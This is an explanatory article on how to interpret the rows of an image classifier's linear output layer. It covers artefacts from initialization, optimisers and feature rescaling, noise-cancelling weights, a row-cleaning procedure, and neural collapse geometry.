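# Interpreting the rows of the linear output layer in image classifiers

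## What the output layer computes and what its rows are

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tulip" or "fire engine". Most of the network turns the pixels into a list of numbers called the feature vector. The last step, the output layer, is a linear map that turns the feature vector into one score per class. Its weights form a matrix with one row per class. Related classes often have similar rows, so the row for leopard may be close to the row for tiger. The whole matrix can sometimes be treated as a map of how the classes are related, but a trained matrix usually contains both these relationships and artefacts, which are patterns that come from the random numbers at the start of training, the loss function, the architecture or the number of images per class.

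### From feature vector to prediction

Let h be the feature vector and d its length. In AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, d is 4,096, as Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in *Interpretability*, note in a University of Washington lecture; in the smaller EfficientNet-B0 it is 1,280. With K classes, the weights of the output layer form a matrix W with K rows and d columns. The software library PyTorch stores them in this layout, outputs by inputs, so the row of class k can be read straight out of a saved model. The score of class k, its logit, is

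z_k = w_k · h + b_k

where w_k is the row and b_k a single number, the bias. The dot product multiplies each weight by the matching feature and adds up the results. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all K exponentials.

The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) uses an image with logits of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. If the feature vector were h = (2, 1) and all biases were zero, the rows in this table would produce those logits. For example, the cat logit would be 1.0 × 2 + 1.2 × 1 = 3.2.

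| Class | Row | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1.0, 1.2) | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 |
| car | (2.3, 0.5) | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.87 |
| frog | (−1.1, 0.5) | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The network predicts car. If the image shows a cat, the prediction is wrong, and cross-entropy, the usual training loss, measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, here −log 0.13 = 2.04. Training lowers the average loss over many images. It usually adjusts W, the biases and the rest of the network together, so the features change while the rows are adapting to them.

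Before training, the rows contain no information about the classes. By default, PyTorch draws each weight at random between −1/√d and 1/√d, which is about ±0.028 when d is 1,280. The logits are then roughly equal, so the loss is close to log K, or about 2.3 for ten classes.

### Three readings of a row

The oldest way to read a row is as a template that the classifier compares with the image. This works best when no deep network precedes the output layer and the features are the pixels themselves. The online course ml4a trains such a classifier on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each of the classifier's ten rows has 784 weights, one per pixel, so a row can be drawn as an image, with the lowest weight black and the highest white. The ten images look like blurred digits. The row for 0 is a pale ring with a dark centre, because training raises the weights on the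 ring, where ink is evidence for a 0, and lowers those in the centre, where ink is evidence for another digit. The classifier gets about 90% of digits right.

Even here, how the templates look depends on training choices unrelated to the digits. scikit-learn's *MNIST classification using multinomial logistic + L1* fits the same kind of model with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of every weight and drives about 80% of them to exactly zero. Test accuracy is still above 80%. An empty patch in one of these templates may therefore reflect the penalty, so it is weak evidence about whether ink in that spot matters.

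Templates also get much worse when the images vary more. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ml4a's linear classifier reaches 37% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. Its rows for airplane and ship have blue edges, from sky and water, and little else that a person would recognise. Each class has only one row to cover all its poses. Johnson (2019) gives the example of a horse template with two heads, as one would expect from averaging left-facing and right-facing horses.

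The prototype reading compares feature vectors instead of pixels. It treats a row as the typical direction of its class in feature space, and the logit as a measure of how far an image's feature vector points that way. Calvin University's *Image Embeddings*, a course notebook, trains EfficientNet-B0 to distinguish five kinds of flower, which gives a W of 5 by 1,280, and sorts the test images by their dot product with the row for roses, from the most "rosy" to the least. The notebook draws the rows as arrows from the origin because they are directions, not points. A feature vector twice as long in the same direction gets twice the score, bias aside, so the highest-scoring image is not necessarily the one whose feature vector is closest to the row.

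There is good evidence that classification accuracy depends mostly on the directions of the rows. In *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) took five networks trained on ImageNet-21K, which has some 21,000 classes, and kept only the rows for the 1,000 classes in the standard ImageNet test. They classified the test images once with the ordinary logits and once with only the cosine of the angle between row and feature vector, which ignores the biases and the lengths of the rows. Using only the cosine lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, for example from 83.29% to 82.67% for ConvNeXt.

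This result supports the prototype reading for each class separately, but it does not show how the rows of different classes relate to each other, because a matrix whose rows were all at equal angles could pass the same test. Calling a row a "prototype" also does not mean that it is a copy of a typical image's features. Rows do tend to align with the average features of their classes late in training, but Méndez and colleagues found that rows and image features occupy separate regions of the space, and that a small network could tell them apart 99.75% of the time.

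Li and colleagues also call the softmax classifier multinomial logistic regression. The weights are then regression coefficients, which describe how the odds between two classes change with a feature. In the example above, the log-odds of car against cat are 5.1 − 3.2 = 1.9. Raising the first feature by one unit adds 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 3.7. As with any regression coefficient, a weight depends on the units of its feature and on which other features are in the model. If two features nearly always rise together, training can put the weight on either of them, so a weight near zero is poor evidence that the feature is unrelated to the class.

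### Why a heat map of W is hard to read

In the MNIST digit classifier, the weights for each digit can be drawn as an image because each weight corresponds to a pixel, and neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same pen stroke. In a deep network, the columns of W correspond to features whose order is arbitrary, so drawing W as a grid of coloured cells produces stripes and blotches. Shuffling the features and their columns together would change the picture completely but leave every prediction the same.

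A vertical stripe is a column with large weights for many classes. The feature may matter to all of them, or its values may be small, so that only large weights give it influence on the logits. The heat map looks the same in both cases. Blotches depend on which classes and which features happen to be adjacent.

When ml4a inserts ten hidden units between the pixels and the digit scores, each output row has only ten numbers, one per hidden unit, and can no longer be read as a template. The row for 0 can still be interpreted, but only after drawing the weights of the hidden units, which is possible because they connect directly to pixels. The drawings show that the row has high weights on units that respond to ink along the outer rim and low weights on units that respond to ink in the middle. The 1,280 features at the end of a deep network don't connect directly to pixels, so they can't be drawn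 this way.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss et al., 2021) compares interpreting weights to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights are like the program's instructions, which can all be inspected, but an instruction that combines two unlabelled memory locations is hard to understand without knowing what the locations hold. The paper labels units using feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates a given unit. If a unit responds to car windows, a weight from it can then be read as the effect of car windows on the unit it feeds into. Some units respond to several unrelated things, so a single label does not always fit.

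The same article describes a striking pattern that comes from the network's architecture. In networks that end with global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image, the weights of the last few convolutional layers form horizontal bands. These layers come just before the output layer, so the bands are not in W itself, but someone who didn't know about the link to pooling might spend a long time looking for their meaning in the images.

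Comparing whole rows avoids part of this difficulty. The cosine between two rows adds up contributions from all the columns, so computing it doesn't depend on the columns' order or require interpreting any of them. A researcher can establish that the rows for leopard and tiger are similar without knowing whether the similarity comes from spots, whiskers or jungle backgrounds.

### The 2018 plot of CIFAR-100 rows

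Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to show that rows group by meaning. Their paper, *Global Semantic Consistency for Zero-Shot Learning*, is about recognising classes that have no training images. They fixed the last layer of a network to a table of class attributes instead of training it in the usual way, and the network did well. They then guessed that the rows of an ordinarily trained output layer could serve as descriptions of the classes. To check, they trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and plotted the 100 rows using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In the plot, bicycle was near motorcycle, oak near maple and leopard near tiger.

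This is historically interesting, and the guess has held up reasonably well, but the paper's evidence for it is weak. A hundred classes form 4,950 pairs, and the paper names three of them, picked out by eye. It does not count the neighbours that make no sense or compare the plot with one in which the class names have been shuffled. It includes similar plots for two other datasets, but does not check whether a second network trained on CIFAR-100 would give the same neighbours.

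A better count would not have made the plot reliable, because t-SNE discards the information that matters most here. For each point, the method converts the distances to all other points into neighbour probabilities by taking exponentials of the negative squared distances and dividing them by their sum. It then arranges the points in the plane so that their neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. Adding the same constant to every squared distance in the original data shrinks each exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the plot does not change. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this fact to prove that any t-SNE plot, however neatly clustered, can also come from points that are almost exactly equidistant. In an example with 200 such points, changing the squared distances by about 1% was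 enough to produce completely different plots.

Such a method is poorly suited to the rows of an output layer, because training tends to push them towards equal spacing. Adding a constant preserves the order of the distances, so motorcycle may well be the closest row to bicycle. But the plot cannot show whether it is closer by a wide margin or by one so small that the next training run would reverse it.

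### What a general relationship requires

A pattern in the rows should count as a general relationship between classes only if it is stronger than expected by chance, appears in other networks, agrees with a measure not taken from the rows, and predicts something new.

Chance is the easiest explanation to test and probably the one people skip most often. Some pairs of rows will be the closest in any matrix, even a random one, and a person who knows the class names can think of a reason why many of those pairs should be similar. Shuffling the names and measuring again roughly shows how much agreement chance alone produces.

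A pattern that beats chance in one network may still come from that network's random starting weights or an accident in its training. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, compared the rows of ten ImageNet classifiers, five convolutional networks and five vision transformers, and found similar broad groups of classes across them. This is encouraging, but an artefact of the loss or architecture will also recur in every network that shares it, as the horizontal bands do.

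An outside measure is therefore needed. The most common is WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy in which a chihuahua is a dog, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. The ImageNet classes come from WordNet. According to Méndez and colleagues, the 1,000 classes of the standard set are all at the bottom of the hierarchy, so "chihuahua" is a class and "mammal" is not. Two classes count as close if a short path through the hierarchy connects them. A coarser method sorts classes into superclasses, which are broader groups such as dogs or vehicles. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 superclasses of five classes each, and in each of the three pairs that Wu and colleagues named, both classes belong to the same superclass.

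However, WordNet groups words by meaning, while a classifier learns from how things look. Sharks and dolphins look alike, but in WordNet sharks are fish and dolphins are mammals. If their rows are similar, the similarity may be real and still lower the rows' agreement with WordNet. Testing whether rows reflect meaning therefore requires a different outside measure from testing whether they reflect appearance.

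Prediction is the most demanding requirement. With enough candidate measures, one will fit the rows of any given network reasonably well after the fact. It is harder to fit a rule on some classes and then predict the row of a class left out of the fitting. *CAST* (2026) attempts a version of this by computing a row for a class absent from the classifier's training, starting only from a text model's numerical representation of the class.

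## Parts of a row that the training loss leaves undetermined

Two output layers can give the same probabilities for every image and still have different row similarity matrices. The training loss depends on the rows only through the predictions, so it is the same for both layers. Which matrix training produces depends on the random starting weights, the optimiser and any penalty on the weights. Some similarities between rows are therefore unrelated to the images and are worth removing before testing anything else.

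### Adding one vector to every row

Suppose someone adds the same vector v to every row. Every logit then rises by the same amount, c = v · h. In the softmax, each exponential gains a factor of e^c, which cancels:

e^(z_k + c) / Σ_j e^(z_j + c) = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The probabilities stay the same for every image, but the cosines between rows can change a great deal. Adding (3, 3) to the cat, car and frog rows of the earlier example has this effect:

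| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| cat, car | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| cat, frog | −0.26 | 0.97 |
| car, frog | −0.80 | 0.88 |

The network still gives car a probability of 0.87, but someone who saw only the second set of cosines would probably conclude that cats, cars and frogs are closely related.

### What happens to the average row during training

Whether a trained network contains such a shared vector depends on how training moves the rows. For an image of class t, the cross-entropy loss is

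L = −z_t + log Σ_j e^(z_j)

Its derivative with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Since z_k = w_k · h + b_k, the gradient for the row is

∂L/∂w_k = (p_k − y_k) h

Gradient descent moves each row against its gradient, so the correct class's row moves towards the feature vector and all the other rows move away from it. If the image in the example shows a cat, the gradients are −0.870h for cat, 0.869h for car and 0.001h for frog. The gradients sum to zero for any image because the probabilities and the labels each sum to one.

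A language model's output layer has one row per token (a word or part of a word). *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with or without momentum, leaves the average of these rows at its initial value throughout training. The same argument applies to an image classifier with a softmax.

This leftover is usually small. The average of K independent random rows is about 1/√K times as long as a single row, or about 3% with 1,000 classes and 32% with ten. Rows also tend to grow during training, which makes the leftover matter less.

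Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so it also shrinks the average row. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step of SGD multiplies the average row by 1 − ηλ, whatever the images are. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Neural Mechanics* on VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. They tracked the sum of each column of the final layer over the classes for 100 epochs, and the measured curves matched the predicted exponential decay almost perfectly.

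The decay can be slow, however. With their batches of 256 images, 100 epochs take about 39,000 steps. At their learning rate of 0.1, a decay strength of 0.0001 would leave about 68% of the initial average row after those steps, while 0.005 would leave practically nothing. Knowing that a model was trained with weight decay is therefore not enough to conclude that the average row is gone.

### Optimisers and losses that move the average row

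Under Adam, a widely used optimiser, the steps generally don't sum to zero over the classes, even though the gradients do. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's past gradients, and these divisors differ between rows.

An optimiser that keeps only the sign of each gradient is an extreme example of this. Suppose there are ten classes, and for one feature the gradient is −0.9 for the correct class and +0.1 for each of the other nine, so the gradients sum to zero. The optimiser raises one weight and lowers nine, each by one full step, so the sum of the ten weights falls by eight steps.

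*Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect in image classifiers as the squared length of the sum of all rows, divided by K. The table gives this value at the end of training for ResNet9 (a small convolutional network) on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images in ten classes).

| Optimiser | Final value | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|
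| SGD | 0.0002 | down more than 99.5% |
| SGD with decoupled weight decay | 0.55 | down 69% |
| Adam | 0.34 | down 81% |
| AdamW | 5.33 | more than doubled |

Adam adds the weight decay term to the gradient before the division, so a large enough weight can reverse the direction of the step. AdamW shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step, which is called decoupled decay. Zhao and colleagues proved that under the sign-only optimiser with decoupled decay and fixed features, the sum of the rows settles at a nonzero value.

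A network's accuracy doesn't show whether its average row is large. When Zhao and colleagues gradually changed the optimiser from AdamW to Adam on MNIST, keeping the total weight decay fixed, the sum of the rows shrank while validation accuracy hardly changed. A network trained with AdamW is likely to have a sizeable average row, and its raw cosines probably can't be trusted at all.

In language models, the shared vector can make up most of a typical row's length. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained a model with 125 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, and the mean of its rows was 82% as long as a typical row. With a modified Adam that uses the same divisor for all rows, the figure was 3%. The correlation between the rows' cosines and published word-similarity scores rose from 5 to 57, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Because the two models were trained separately, the comparison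 doesn't show how much centring the first model's rows after training would have helped.

They attribute the drift to word frequency, since Adam's divisors were larger for common tokens. That can't be the whole explanation for image classifiers, because Fashion-MNIST has the same number of images in each class and the average row still grew under AdamW.

With some losses, the shared vector does affect the predictions. Some classifiers use a separate sigmoid for each class, usually because an image can belong to several classes at once. The gradient for row k is then (σ(z_k) − y_k) h, where σ(z_k) is the sigmoid of the logit. The sigmoids don't have to sum to one. For the cat image they are 0.96, 0.99 and 0.15, so the three gradients sum to about 1.1h, and gradient descent moves the average row away from h. Adding a vector to every row would also change every probability. The average row of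 such a classifier is therefore learned, and it mainly reflects the fact that most classes are absent from most images.

Another exception is the z-loss, a penalty on the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator. Adding c to every logit raises that logarithm by c. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) shows that centring the rows changes the z-loss but not the cross-entropy. With this penalty the average row is no longer arbitrary, although it still has no effect on the softmax probabilities.

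### Directions that the features don't occupy

For each training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a row is a multiple of the example's feature vector h. Under SGD, the total change in a row is therefore a weighted sum of the feature vectors that occurred during training. If a direction is perpendicular to all of them, the row's component in that direction keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it.

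If a feature is zero for every image, its column in W receives no gradient and keeps its random starting values. The same can happen on a larger scale when someone fits only a new output layer on a trained network. With 1,000 training images and 1,280 features, the feature vectors span at most 1,000 directions, so every row keeps its starting values in at least 280 directions orthogonal to those. When the whole network is trained, the features change too, so a row keeps its exact starting value along a direction only if no feature vector had a component along it at any point in training. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so it can move a row even in directions where no feature vector has ever had a component, unless the direction is a single feature that is always zero.

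Random components left over from initialization usually make rows look less similar than their learned parts are. Independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so they add to the lengths of the rows but hardly change their dot products. If the leftover component makes up half of each row's squared length, a cosine of 0.6 between the learned parts falls to about 0.3 between the full rows. Two networks that start from the same random seed are an exception. They share their leftover components, so a comparison between them may misleadingly look like a successful replication.

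The same problem occurs, less severely, in directions where the features vary only slightly. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has a standard deviation of 0.01. Changing the first feature's weight by 5 typically changes the logit by 5, while the same change to the second feature's weight typically changes it by 0.05. The second change barely affects the loss, so that weight may stay near its starting value or depend mostly on a few unusual training images. The cosine between two rows nevertheless gives both weights the same importance.

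In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that this happens in image classifiers. They trained small networks on MNIST with a bilinear layer, which multiplies pairs of linear combinations of its inputs, before the output layer. This lets the score for a digit be written as a weighted sum over pairs of inputs. They used the digit's output row to compute the matrix of these weights, then found its eigenvectors and drew them as images. The leading eigenvectors show the patterns that affect the digit's score most.

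In networks trained without regularisation, these patterns put weight on isolated pixels far from the digit. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of that weight and produced patterns that looked like pen strokes. Although the patterns changed greatly, test accuracy varied by less than a percentage point. It was 97.6% without noise, peaked at 98.1% with moderate noise and fell to 97.2% with the heaviest noise.

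A likely reason is that the noise makes every pixel vary. A weight on a pixel that is almost always blank does not increase the loss in ordinary training, but once the pixel is noisy, the weight disturbs the score and training shrinks the weight. Other common methods did not have this effect. Weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvectors but barely changed their appearance, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, made little difference even at rates above 0.5. Shifting the images only spread the stray weights into smoother patches.

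These patterns are not direct evidence about the rows of a large classifier, because they combine the output row with earlier weights and come from tiny networks. They do show that a network trained with ordinary weight decay can reach good accuracy with weights that have little to do with the shape of a digit. Such weights can be harmful. Pearce and colleagues made an unregularised network misclassify digits by using masks that altered only edge pixels active in fewer than 1% of images.

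### The same predictions with different cosines

So far the features have stayed fixed. If they can change too, there is far more freedom. For any invertible matrix A,

W h = (W A⁻¹)(A h)

A network with rows W A⁻¹ and feature vectors A h produces the same logits as the original for every image. Suppose the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, and

A⁻¹ = [[1, 0], [1, 1]]

The new rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. The feature vector (2, 1) becomes (2, −1), and the logits are still 2 and 1. For any set of linearly independent rows, some A makes them all perpendicular and another makes them all nearly parallel, so predictions alone barely constrain the cosines.

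Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, made a version of this argument for recommender systems. These systems often represent each user and each item, such as a film, as a vector and predict the user's interest in the item from the dot product. The item vectors correspond to the rows of an output layer, and the user vectors to the feature vectors. Multiplying one dimension by 3 in all the item vectors and dividing it by 3 in all the user vectors leaves every dot product the same but changes the cosines between items.

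Whether training permits this rescaling depends on the penalty. Steck and colleagues studied two penalties, using linear models that can be solved exactly. The first penalises the product of the user and item vectors, which is equivalent to a kind of dropout on the inputs. Rescaling doesn't change the product, so all the rescaled solutions are equally good. With as many dimensions as items, one of these solutions has a cosine of zero between every pair of different items. The second penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, much as weight decay does. It permits only rotations of the space, which don't change cosines.

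They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Under the first penalty, three reasonable scalings of the same solution gave very different similarities between items. They advise against using cosines blindly. They expect the problem to be at least as bad in deep networks, because different layers often have different kinds of regularisation.

This warning is correct, but separate penalties on W and the features restrict the choice of A somewhat, because they favour a balance between the two. Suppose a column of W has a squared length of 9 and the corresponding feature has a total squared size of 1 over the training images, giving a penalty of 10. Multiplying the feature by √3 and dividing the column by √3 makes both terms equal to 3. This lowers the penalty to 6, the minimum possible without changing the product of the column and the feature.

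In a deep network, weight decay applies to the weights that produce a feature, not to the feature itself, so the balance is between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Kunin and colleagues analysed this for ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. In the limit of very small training steps and without weight decay, the difference between the squared lengths of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights stays at its starting value. In their experiments, strong enough weight decay shrank this difference towards zero. This makes the scaling less arbitrary, but does not show that it is the right one for measuring similarity. Steck and colleagues leave that question open even for their second penalty.

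ReLU rules out most matrices. The feature vector (2, −1) in the example above contains a negative number, which a ReLU cannot output. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) works out which linear maps can pass through an activation function. For ReLU, these maps can only reorder the features and multiply each by a positive number, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) summarises. Reordering leaves the cosines between rows unchanged, but multiplying can change them, which is the rescaling problem that Steck and colleagues warn about. For example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Dividing the first feature by 3 and tripling its column gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8.

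Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, argues that the problem comes from how people train the vectors, not from the cosine. If training forces every vector to have length 1, rescaling a dimension would usually break that constraint. Normalising after training doesn't solve the problem, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected the directions. Bouhsine also concedes that batch normalisation, dropout and weight decay each select a scaling in deep networks, and that their combined effect is hard to see.

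The argument is sound as a general recommendation, but the proof has a gap that matters for output layers. It fixes the lengths of only one of the two sets of vectors and assumes that this is enough. Consider the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first column by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1 but have a cosine of 0.5. Fixing the lengths of K rows puts K conditions on d scaling factors, one per feature, so some freedom always remains when there are more features than classes, as there often are. Fixing the lengths of the feature vectors as well removes this freedom if the images are varied enough, because each image then adds a condition.

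Most standard classifiers fix neither length. Many have a normalisation layer shortly before the output layer, but it usually multiplies each feature by a learned number, so the features can be rescaled again. It is therefore safest to treat the scale of each feature as partly arbitrary, unless the training method clearly fixes it.

### Weights that cancel noise

Even if the loss determined every weight exactly, a large weight would not necessarily mean that its feature is related to the class. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why with examples from brain recordings, where researchers had been using classifier weights to decide which parts of the brain respond to a task.

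In the simplest case, one feature contains a signal s that indicates the class, plus noise n, such as a heartbeat. A second feature contains only the noise:

x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n

Subtracting the second feature from the first recovers the signal best, so the weights are (1, −1). They are equal in magnitude, although the second feature is uninformative about the class on its own. It would also be wrong to treat that feature as evidence against the class, as a negative weight would normally suggest.

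A feature that doesn't differ between the classes can even get the larger weight. In another example from the same paper, two classes differ only in the first of two features, but the noise in the two features is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). The first feature has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the second 0.04, and the weighted combination 0.92.

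Haufe and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, Σ. For a single output with weights w, the corrected pattern is

a = Σ w / Var(w · x)

Each entry of a tells how strongly a feature varies with the output. Suppose that in the first example the signal has variance 1, the noise has variance 4, and the two are independent. Then

Σ = [[5, 4], [4, 4]]

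and Σ multiplied by (1, −1) is (1, 0). The output is s, with variance 1, so the corrected pattern is also (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first feature contains the signal. The original weights can be read directly only in special cases, such as when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

For several outputs, the formula is Σ Wᵀ times the inverse of the outputs' covariance matrix, where each row of W holds one output's weights. In a softmax classifier, the logits always sum to a constant after centring, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. Correcting each row separately with the single-output formula avoids this problem.

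Noise cancelling can also make the rows of unrelated classes similar. Suppose three features are s₁ + n, s₂ + n and n, where s₁ and s₂ are independent signals for two classes and n is noise, which in a photograph might be something like overall brightness. The rows that recover the signals are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their cosine is 0.5, entirely because both use the third weight to remove the noise. This is perhaps the most troublesome case, because the weights are useful, stable and shared between classes but don't reflect any relationship between them.

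### Cleaning the rows in three steps

The first step is to centre the rows by subtracting the average row from each:

w̃_k = w_k − (1/K) Σ_j w_j

Centring the rows, by subtracting their mean from each one, removes any vector they all share, whether it comes from the starting weights or from Adam. In a softmax classifier, this leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged and takes almost no compute, so it is rarely worth skipping. In a classifier with separate sigmoids, centring removes something the network has learned, so it makes sense to report the cosines both with and without it.

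Centring also makes the cosines between rows depend on the mix of classes. Suppose a classifier has eight dog breeds and two kinds of truck. All the dog rows share one component of length 1, the truck rows share another, perpendicular to it, and each row has its own component of length 0.5, perpendicular to all the others. Before centring, the cosine between any two dog rows is 0.8, and so is the cosine between the two truck rows. After centring, the truck rows have a cosine of 0.83 and any two dog rows only 0.18, because the average row that is subtracted consists mostly of the component the dog rows share. The dogs are no less alike in any useful sense, so cosines of centred rows are hard to compare between large and small groups of classes.

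For the same reason, a researcher who studies only some of the classes should subtract the average over all the classes in the softmax. Subtracting the average over only the selected classes would also remove whatever distinguishes them as a group from the rest. Centred rows sum to zero, so the cosines between them tend to be slightly negative even when the rows are random. The cosines are also slightly negative in the equal-angle arrangement that training tends to produce.

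The second step is to project the rows onto the directions that the features occupy. This requires running a large set of images through the network, computing the covariance matrix Σ of their feature vectors and finding its eigenvectors. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors with non-negligible variance. Each centred row then becomes

U Uᵀ w̃_k

This removes what remains of the initial weights in directions where the features don't vary. It also removes weights in any direction where the features have the same non-zero value for every image, but those weights only add a constant to each logit, as the bias does.

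It is hard to decide which variances are negligible. They often decline gradually, with no obvious cutoff, and a direction with little variance may still matter. If one class in 1,000 differs from all the others by a distance g along some direction, and there is no other variation along it, the variance is only about g²/1,000, so a careless cutoff could delete the direction that identifies that class. Similarly, removing the weights on the edge pixels that Pearce and colleagues exploited would hide a real weakness of the network.

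Using too few images causes a similar problem. With 500 images, the covariance matrix has at most 499 directions with nonzero variance, so the analysis would drop at least 781 of the 1,280 directions, including some along which other images vary. It is better to use many more images than features, include similar numbers from every class, and repeat the analysis with several cutoffs. A similarity that appears at only one cutoff is probably not worth interpreting.

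The third step is to compare the cosines with a similarity that takes the features into account:

S = W̃ Σ W̃ᵀ

where W̃ is the matrix of centred rows, without the projection. Directions with no variance contribute nothing to S, so it doesn't need the second step. The entry for two classes is the covariance of their centred logits over the images. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two variances turns it into a correlation, which can be set beside the cosine.

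Unlike the cosines, S doesn't depend on A. If the features become A h, their covariance matrix becomes A Σ Aᵀ, while the rows become W̃ A⁻¹. The new similarity is

(W̃ A⁻¹)(A Σ Aᵀ)(W̃ A⁻¹)ᵀ = W̃ Σ W̃ᵀ

The earlier pair of rows gives a numerical example of this. We leave out the centring here because centring a set of only two rows makes them exact opposites. With rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and uncorrelated features of variance 1, the cosine and the covariance-weighted similarity are both 0. After the change, the rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the covariance matrix is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. The cosine rises to 0.71, but the covariance-weighted similarity is still 0. It is also 0 for the two rows that cancel the same noise, whose cosine was 0.5.

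S is not always a better measure than the plain cosine. It describes how the logits vary together, and one can compute it from the logits alone. It therefore depends on the choice of images, and two classes with perpendicular rows can have a high value because the features they use tend to occur together. A few directions with very large variance, such as one that separates animals from vehicles, can also hide finer relationships that the cosines would show.

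The two measures are most useful together. If leopard and tiger are close on both, their similarity is unlikely to come from an arbitrary scaling of the features. If they are close only by cosine, the likely causes are scaling, the cancelling of shared noise, or weights in directions with little variance. If they are close only by S, the similarity probably comes from the features rather than the rows.

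## Row geometry that training produces whatever the classes are

Centring and projection remove patterns that do not affect the loss, but training also produces a pattern because it lowers the loss. When a network trains for a long time on equal numbers of images per class, its rows move towards an arrangement in which every pair of rows is equally far apart. The row for leopard is then no closer to the row for tiger than to the row for fire engine. Relationships between classes can show only as departures from this arrangement, but rare classes, the choice of labels and a shortage of dimensions also cause departures.

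### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described this pattern and named it neural collapse. They trained 480 networks from three convolutional families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, with the same number of images in every class. Training ran for 300 or 350 passes through the images, well past the point where a network classified almost all of them correctly. Four changes, known as NC1 to NC4, occurred together in this late stage. In the table, μ_k is the mean feature vector of class k and μ is the mean feature vector over all images.

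| Label | What happens | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Feature vectors gather at their class means | the covariance within classes goes to 0 |
| NC2 | The centred class means form a simplex frame | the lengths of μ_k − μ become equal, and their cosines go to −1/(K−1) |
| NC3 | The rows line up with the centred class means | w_k approaches c(μ_k − μ), with the same c for every class |
| NC4 | The network picks the class with the nearest mean | the largest logit belongs to the class with the smallest distance from h to μ_k |

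NC2 and NC3 together imply that the rows form a simplex frame too. Papyan and colleagues proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 when the output layer is the best possible for its features, so the features determine the rows' geometry.

NC3 relates the rows to centred class means, and the centring is easy to overlook. After a ReLU, no feature is negative, so the cosine between two raw class means can't be negative either. The raw means therefore can't form a simplex frame, which requires negative cosines, and comparing them with the rows can make the alignment look worse than it is.

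### Why the cosine is −1/(K−1)

Suppose K rows all have length r, sum to zero and have the same cosine c for every pair. The squared length of their sum is zero, and multiplying it out gives K products of a row with itself and K(K−1) products of two different rows:

0 = ‖Σ_k w_k‖² = K r² + K(K−1) r² c

Dividing by K r² gives 1 + (K−1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K−1).

| Classes | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
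| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° |
| 100 | −0.0101 | 90.6° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.06° |

No arrangement of K equally long rows can have a wider angle between its closest pair than the simplex frame, in which every pair has cosine −1/(K−1). The squared length of the rows' sum can't be negative, so the average cosine between pairs is at least −1/(K−1), and the closest pair's cosine is at least the average. The simplex frame needs at least K−1 dimensions, which most image classifiers have.

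Even if the angles between rows differ, the same equation fixes their average cosine. Any 1,000 centred rows of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of −0.001, whether they have collapsed, are random or encode detailed similarities between animals. Detecting collapse therefore requires measuring the spread of the cosines.

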